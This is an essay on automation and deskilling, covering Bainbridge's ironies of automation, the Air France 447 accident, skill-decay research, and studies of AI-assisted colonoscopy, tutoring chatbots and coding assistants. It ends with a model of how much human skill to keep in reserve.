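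Fewer people can now do the first job, so its pay should rise and its employment should fall. The opposite should happen in the second job, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson found this pattern in two real occupations where computers took over the routine tasks.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left to people | Mostly solving problems and making decisions | Mostly counting, stocking and weighing |
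| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39%, compared with roughly 25% for all workers, while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13%, and their number almost tripled. The growth of large warehouses probably also created many inventory jobs, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that businesses may have cut accounting clerks simply because each one could now do more.

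To test the idea across all the occupations, they measured expertise by the words in official descriptions of each job's tasks, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of the job. Specialists develop their own vocabulary, so a word that is rare in ordinary reading and turns up mainly in one subject, such as "elasticity" in economics, suggests expertise. They then compared the tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in its 2018 successor. Because the wording differs, they used embeddings to match tasks with similar meanings and identify which tasks each job had lost, kept or gained.

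A rise of one standard deviation in a job's expertise, a large change equal to about three quarters of the gap between proofreaders and electricians, was associated with an 18% rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment per decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

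Pay and expertise might move together for reasons other than automation. Autor and Thompson therefore used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how each job's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules. About two thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine. Relative pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

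The same test gave a weaker result for employment. With all the usable occupations included, the estimate of the effect the theory predicts was close to zero. It became ten times as large, and statistically significant, only when Autor and Thompson left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed. Their theory assumes that every job contains some simple tasks that no machine can do, and too few of these seem to have remained in the four occupations. One of the four covers operators of lathes, milling machines and turning machines. The theory therefore works worst for the workers at the centre of Noble's history, though foreign competition probably removed some of their jobs too.

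Over the whole period, the average expertise of American jobs rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. It increased slightly in ten of twelve broad groups of occupations and declined in farming and mining and in cleaning and protective services. This counts against both the view that automation deskills work in general and the steady rise in skill that Kerr and Dunlop expected. But the comparison begins in 1977, after most of the changes that Bright and Braverman described, so it can't show whether they were right about earlier decades.

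Attewell's question about the meaning of skill also applies to Autor and Thompson's measure, which captures something close to rarity. Their method initially rated "mop" as an expert word because it seldom appears in print, and they corrected such cases with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Managers scored too low because officials describe their work in vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Official descriptions probably also leave out a machinist's ability to judge a cut by its sound.

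The pay figures track occupations rather than the people who held those jobs in 1980. An accounting clerk who lost the job in 1995 isn't counted in the occupation's higher pay in 2018. Some of the fall in inventory clerks' pay may come from less experienced people entering the occupation, which Autor and Thompson could not separate from lower pay for the same people. Losing the simple tasks can be as dangerous for a worker as losing the expert ones, because the better job that remains may go to someone else.

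### Machine tools and software built around skill

Cooley thought engineers could avoid much of this by designing equipment for skilled people. He was especially worried about designers. Taylor's methods had at first made office work more interesting by moving the thinking there from the shop floor, but computers now let companies divide up office work too. At a meeting of the British Computer Society, architects reported that colleagues who had spent two or three years using programs like HARNESS had trouble finding ordinary design work because employers regarded them as deskilled. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that a redesigned job can damage a person's prospects even if the person has forgotten nothing.

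For machinists, Cooley favoured a method that researchers had developed in the 1970s, which he called programming "by doing". The machinist sees the workpiece, the tool and the clamps on a screen and "cuts" the part there by turning a crank or moving a joystick. The computer records the movements and passes them to the real machine. The machinist needs no programming language, which was also the main attraction of record-playback, and practice cuts waste no metal. Cooley complained that large companies and funding bodies showed no enthusiasm for the method, which he blamed on politics rather than technology. He did not compare costs, so the companies may also have had commercial doubts.

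He did find one large sponsor, the European Community, which in the mid-1980s gave £3.8 million over three years to a project with nine partners in three countries. Danish teams were to develop the design software, German teams the planning software and British teams the manufacturing system. The worker was to "dominate the machine rather than the other way round", and the designers were to treat the worker's judgment as valid scientific knowledge. Howard Rosenbrock worked on a similar scheme in Manchester and edited a book about it, *Designing Human-Centred Technology* (1989). Neither project changed how most manufacturers built their factories.

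From about 1980, manufacturers sold machine tools that a machinist could program at the machine by entering dimensions and choosing operations from a menu. A shop can let its machinists write the programs, or have an office write them and leave the machinists to press the start button. Braverman was right that the machine doesn't determine how much skill the job requires. But employers who own the same machine and compete in the same market make different choices, which is harder to explain if competition forces all of them to remove skill.

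Rosenbrock's approach to design software did much better, and control engineers now routinely work from displays like those in his program. These engineers probably had an advantage over the machinists, because employers already paid them for their judgment and often let them choose their own tools.

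## What automation leaves the operator to do

Bright's machine operator had an easier job than the machinist. In process-plant control rooms and aircraft cockpits, automation can make the operator's job harder, because the tasks that remain may be the hardest ones. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony, meaning a result directly opposite to what people expected.

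She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and wants to eliminate them. She answered that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. She gave no figures. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish, because some errors are reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began. Like Licklider, she also noticed that the operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate. The job can then become an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little support for the operator.

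A plant that can't simply stop needs an operator for the tasks automation leaves over, which are watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Designers' errors and the incomplete models that Hoos discussed don't justify keeping an operator on their own.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge relied on vigilance research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than half an hour when very little happens, which makes monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible". This overstates Mackworth's finding, because his watchers still caught most of the double steps. But an operator watching for a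 fault that comes once a year has far less to stay alert for than someone watching for a double step every few minutes.

An automatic alarm therefore has to do most of the monitoring. Somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch a reliable alarm any better than a reliable plant. Making them write readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A second alarm that monitors the first can help. If each fails on one occasion in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one in a million. If they share a power supply, the second alarm adds much less protection.

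The operator still has to work out what an alarm means. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2018 review by Barry Strauch that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes an oil pipeline that broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Strauch had taken part in the official investigation. Alarms went off almost at once in the control room, hundreds of miles away in Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators blamed a "column separation", a gap in the oil that can form where a pipeline crosses uneven ground. The remedy for a gap is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis, and more than 800,000 gallons escaped.

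Bainbridge thought monitoring was hardest when a company had installed a computer to make better decisions than people could. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. Operators can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If they disagree with one, they have to set their own judgment against the computer's, even though the company installed the computer because human judgment seemed inadequate.

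Suppose a computer blends fuel from eight tanks and recalculates the mixture every minute to meet a dozen limits at the lowest cost. The operator can't redo the calculation but can send a sample of the fuel to the laboratory. Verifying a result is often easier than producing it, so checking the computer's work is impossible only when the operator has no independent measurement of the result or gets one too late.

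Checking a computer's decisions takes effort even when it is feasible. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. She recommended that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow. Following this advice means giving up some of the speed or efficiency that justified buying the computer.

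### Taking over

An experienced operator moves a flow to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the flow swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that because skill decays without practice, a formerly experienced operator may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Such an operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

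Something similar happened on a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. According to Strauch, the captain and another senior officer had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the turns worse, and then left the bridge. The second mate switched to manual steering, as officers are supposed to do, but his corrections produced larger and larger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The mate did not know about the settings, so his lack of practice may have mattered less than his lack of information.

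Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge observed that they kept mostly predictions and plans in mind, rather than a list of readings. They might know, for example, that a tank would fill in 20 minutes and that they would then have to open another. An operator who has only been watching lacks much of this knowledge and, if time is short, has to act without it. Conditions are also likely to be abnormal, since otherwise the automation would have handled them. Taking over therefore requires more skill and less other work than usual, but the opposite is likely.

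### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators recovered its recorders almost two years later, and BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight to the second.

At about 2:00 universal time, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots remained. The aircraft was flying on autopilot at 35,000 feet in an area of storm clouds. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

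At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls". The aircraft rolled to the right, and he corrected with large movements while pulling the nose up. Because the speed readings were inconsistent, the flight-control computers had switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacked the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wing meets the air at so steep an angle that it loses much of its lift. A stall warning sounded briefly. After eleven seconds the other pilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings, and he began reading out messages in a disorganized way. He then saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he applied full thrust and pulled up.

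During the next minute the aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, which sounded for 54 seconds. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. The stall continued, but the warning then stopped because the system rejected measurements of the wing's angle to the air whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

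Just after 2:12 the pilot flying said he had no more displays. About fifteen seconds later he correctly pushed the nose down. The measurements became valid again, which brought back the stall warning. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted to the warning by pulling up, which silenced it. At 2:13:32 he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet, and soon afterwards both copilots moved their control sticks at the same time. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

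Much of this fits Bainbridge's description of takeover. The copilots had to act suddenly, in abnormal conditions, with a poor understanding of the fault and too much to do. But the copilot who was flying had been at the controls since take-off and knew the altitude, temperature and weather. The fault was also simpler than it looked. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the standard procedure was to set a nose angle and thrust from memory and then look up more exact values. Alternate law keeps an aircraft nearly level even if the pilot doesn't pull on the stick. Doing nothing would still have become unsafe before long, because the crew had just slowed down and the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required.

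BEA compared the accident with 17 similar incidents whose crews survived to describe them. Some of these crews began by controlling the nose angle and thrust, but they rarely used the procedure either, and many thought the stall warning made no sense, so confusion was a normal reaction. BEA found it fairly easy to understand why the flying pilot first pulled on the stick, but could only suggest reasons why he kept pulling.

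Automation contributed to the accident by doing so much of the high-altitude flying that pilots got no practice at it. It then handed control back when the airspeed readings became unreliable and the stall protection ended. As the pilot pulled back on the stick, the automatic trim moved the tailplane towards nose-up, and it stayed there.

Airbus could have improved the displays without automating any less. The flight-control computers detected the blocked probes, but the pilots got no message saying so, only a rapid series of messages about the consequences. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made them afraid of flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the nose should go up. No instrument showed the wing's angle to the air.

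Training was mainly the airline's responsibility. Neither copilot had practised high-altitude hand flying or the high-altitude procedure for unreliable speeds. They had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger, and knew the stall warning was coming. Other causes had little to do with automation. The captain left no instructions for crossing the storm zone, and the copilots did not tell each other clearly what they were trying to do. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had decided to fit a different probe. The first aircraft received the new probe on 30 May, two days before the crash.

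The accident is good evidence that qualified pilots can fail when they suddenly have to take control, but not that automation made the crash inevitable. A message naming the fault, or practice in the right conditions, might have prevented it.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* adds that the court thought they could have prevented the disaster by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the lower court found some imprudence but no indisputable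 causal link with the crash. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would take the case to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation.

The conviction is compatible with the BEA's account of the pilots' errors, because a company can be legally responsible for putting pilots in a position where such errors are likely. If the conviction stands, it will support Bainbridge's reply to designers who blame operators.

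### Remedies and their conditions

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to make takeover unnecessary. If a process is cheap and easy to stop, it should shut down automatically when something goes wrong. Operators can shut it down by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. When a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response has to be automatic, whatever the cost. If designers cannot achieve that and a failure would do unacceptable harm, she thought the plant should not be built.

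When a failure develops a little more slowly, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. Operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator to learn these responses, and designers need to know every category of failure the responses must cover. A primitive simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but not fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies too. Air France's training fell well short of this. Both copilots had done an exercise with unreliable speeds in the months before the accident, but it produced none of the messages that appeared in flight, and they knew the scenario.

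Operators can also stay in practice by running the process by hand briefly each shift. The owner has to tolerate slightly worse results during that time, and the practice must cover the conditions in which operators might have to take over. Landing by hand would not have taught the Air France copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, so some operators evidently wanted more control than their employers wanted them to have.

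Some airlines have discouraged manual flying. Strauch reports that one airline required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible. When one of its Boeing 777s crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the pilots had not realized that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling the plane's speed.

Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When it could no longer do so, the aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only after a long fall. A system that reported unusual control movements could have alerted them earlier. But the autopilot on Air France 447 did fail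 obviously, with a loud warning, and the pilots still did not know why, so a warning also has to help pilots find the cause.

Training operators to take over costs the most per takeover where automation works best. Suppose a plant has 30 operators who each need $5,000 of training a year, and a serious takeover happens once in ten years. The owner spends $1.5 million on training for each takeover. If the training raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, it pays for itself only when a failed takeover costs more than $3.75 million. A refinery fire could easily cost that much, but a spoiled batch of paper probably would not. Bainbridge suggested that the final irony might be that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

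### Which problems have eased

Serious accidents had become rarer by the time Strauch wrote. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, whereas the two most recent fatal ones he could cite were in 2009 and 2013. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable equipment and better training. Cockpit systems also now warn pilots heading towards a mountain or another aircraft. Bainbridge recommended this kind of help for noticing rare events, and it works because designers know the danger in advance.

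Pilots' monitoring of the automation itself seems to have improved less. Strauch describes three airline accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which the pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The first plane landed about 30 knots too fast, and the other two became too slow on approach. Strauch chose accidents that fit Bainbridge's argument and did not count the times operators took over successfully, so his cases are good evidence that the problem persists but cannot show how often operators fail.

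Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, also found that Bainbridge's ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Mica Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), judged the original warnings still relevant and added five new ironies for AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and reports that the problems have not eased, though it calls the evidence "emerging". A programmer who takes over from an agent after several hours may know as little about its work as an operator called suddenly to a control panel knows about the process. But unlike the Air France pilots, who could not stop the aircraft, the programmer can often leave the software switched off while reading what the agent has done.

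## How skill fades without practice or is never learned

Switching off a coding agent gives a programmer time to read its code, but this helps only if the programmer can still tell good code from bad. Whether people keep such skills when a machine does the daily work depends partly on memory, which psychologists had studied for decades before AI.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned something, stopped using it and later took a test. The average loss grew from 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training to 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at that point does worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

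Without practice, people kept physical skills better than cognitive ones, and speed better than accuracy. They also kept their skill at natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments, better than at artificial ones, such as laboratory mazes. An operator who has to take over a plant may therefore still turn a valve smoothly but be slow to work out which one to turn.

How well people first learned the skill also matters. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who kept practising after they could take apart and reassemble a machine gun later forgot less of the procedure. Measured retention also depends on the type of test, because people can often recognize a right answer they could not have recalled. A multiple-choice refresher exam may therefore make operators look readier than they are.

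The figure of -1.4 can't be used to predict how quickly operators will lose a skill. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, and a student who learned a task last month may forget it faster than a pilot who has done it for twenty years. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results from research more relevant to workplaces, the average loss was only -0.38. Losses were larger after the first day, but they did not grow steadily with the length of the break. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results, criticizes earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of them with short breaks. Plant owners will have to test their operators to find out how long they can safely go without practice.

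### Airline pilots in a simulator

Relying on automation is different from not flying at all, because pilots still watch the autopilot fly and sometimes turn it off. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours. In a simulator, each pilot flew on autopilot, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand without it. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without either aid.

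The pilots also had to navigate by radio beacons instead of using the computer that normally stores and follows the route. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. One was a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, close to what the Air France crew faced in 2009. A copilot carried out the pilots' requests but gave no advice.

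The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on about 10% of assignments when flying by hand and 2% on autopilot, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few pilots. They had more trouble in a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. There, in one of the two manual conditions, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

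The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires. They struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next, and recognize failed instruments. When navigating by beacons, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of almost 4,700 feet, whereas their altitude errors when hand-flying an arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet.

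About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. How often a pilot's mind wandered on autopilot was related to how well that pilot did on the cognitive tasks. Watching closely may therefore be a kind of practice. Alternatively, pilots with a weaker grasp of navigation may find it harder to follow what the computer is doing, and so lose interest.

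Nobody had tested these 16 pilots years earlier, so the study could not measure how much skill each had lost. It was also too small to show that hand-flying needs no practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

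### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors commonly judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The same 19 doctors worked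 in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
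| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The second period had a larger share of men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate. Its patients were also younger, which should have lowered the rate because younger people have fewer adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the period after AI was introduced.

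The other measures did not fall significantly, so some critics, including Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doubt that doctors lost skill. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .071). Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

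A better objection is that more than the software changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The time they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking, would help show whether they did, but the study did not report it, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Zhou also thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

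The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period add to this doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Haste or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI made doctors worse at working without it, and that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in the comparison group had already been affected by it. Both explanations fit the numbers. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those initial rates were partly due to luck.

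Even if AI caused the whole fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, a drop of less than a fifth, which is unlikely to have erased decades of experience in three months. They may instead have come to expect a marker on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. A problem of attention would need a different remedy from lost skill, and it might disappear soon after a clinic removed the software.

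### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
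|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. This fits the idea that any harm is temporary, but it is not strong evidence that there was none. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of experience by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

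Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in adenoma detection during colonoscopies without AI, over three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half its rooms. A letter about their results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, a stable adenoma detection rate could conceal a decline in finding the growths that matter most.

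Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study. Budzyń and two co-authors have described the Polish study as generating hypotheses rather than settling the matter.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The pilots and the Polish doctors had all learned their skills without the tools. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not be able to match. People who learn with AI from the start are in the same position as those later generations.

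In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. After a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised problems in one of three ways. Some used only their books and notes, some could also ask a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of complete answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

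Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam. The hints thus prevented most of the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots helped students learn a great deal.

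Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults who could already program. They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to complete two tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The assisted group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

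Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. People who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. Each group contained only a few people, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. But the Turkish experiment, which randomly assigned students to different kinds of help, found a similar pattern.

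Both experiments tested people soon after they had practised, so neither shows what happens over a whole apprenticeship. The Norwegian trainees are a partial counterexample, since they used AI for months without detectable harm. Their software marked a spot for them to examine, while the chatbots could do the whole exercise. That may explain the different results, though nobody has compared the two kinds of help in the same job.

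### Fewer beginners

An employer can also prevent people from learning a skill by hiring no beginners, as Shell's Houston complex came close to doing in the 1960s. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

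ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but around the same time interest rates rose sharply and technology companies began to correct for having hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in US tax law also made software developers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of their work in the year they paid for it.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to rule out such causes by comparing young workers in different occupations within the same company and by leaving out technology companies, and the decline remained. The comparison rules out anything that affects a whole company equally, but not a general caution about hiring that mainly affects beginners in office jobs. A nervous manager can cancel next year's graduate intake much more easily than dismiss experienced staff. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard,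 2025) linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The American evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced junior hiring, but does not establish how much of the decline AI caused.

These studies count jobs and don't measure skill, and any shortage of skill would appear years later. An individual employer has little reason to prevent one. A company that spends two years teaching a beginner to recognize bad code may lose that person to a competitor that spent nothing, so each company would rather the others did the teaching. Companies have even less reason to train beginners if AI does the simple tasks that used to cover part of the cost of their training.

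### Required practice

Gan and Gan describe several US rules that require workers in dangerous industries to keep in practice. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators must also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

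The three-landing rule for pilots would do little to fix the weaknesses that Casner and colleagues found, since pilots can make three landings without navigating by radio beacon. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. But three years later a government auditor found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots kept those skills, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

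Hospitals could use a similar schedule. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of routine work or simulation with AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The records would take little effort to keep. Practising on patients without AI could mean missing more polyps, depending on how much the tool helps the doctor. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If one of them did 20 of 100 colonoscopies without it, about one or two more patients would go home with an undetected polyp. The software did not measurably improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they would miss almost no additional polyps by practising without it.

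Practicing without the tool therefore worsens results most for the people it helps most, who are often beginners with the most to learn. The patients who receive worse care as a result don't benefit from the practice themselves. Simulators avoid this problem for the cases they cover, and Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

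### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan also show how to calculate how much practice is enough. In their model, an organization uses an automated checker and people to look for errors. The people's skill shrinks by a fixed proportion each period unless it is replaced through practice or training, both of which cost money. The organization foresees this, bears the full harm of any missed error, and chooses the cheapest policy overall. The table shows their simulated results for three checkers after a long spell without a breakdown.

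| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organization keeps no routine practice, since a skilled person adds little while the checker is working. When the checker fails, the staff catch only slightly more than the 12.6% of errors that people without the special training would catch. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's argument without assuming that managers are foolish or dishonest. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, the organization with the strong checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker, 8.8% against 15.0%, so letting the skill fade is reasonable on average even though it does harm during a breakdown.

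An organization that cannot accept this can set a minimum skill level, for example by requiring that staff always be able to catch half of the errors unaided. In the simulation, this requirement raises costs by about 15% with the strong checker. It adds nothing with the weak and medium checkers, because their users keep that much skill anyway.

The reserve has to last until new training takes effect. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the breakdown begins. They must still be at 1 in the last period before help arrives, after three rounds of loss, so they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to work, the starting level must be at least

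required level / q^(L − 1)

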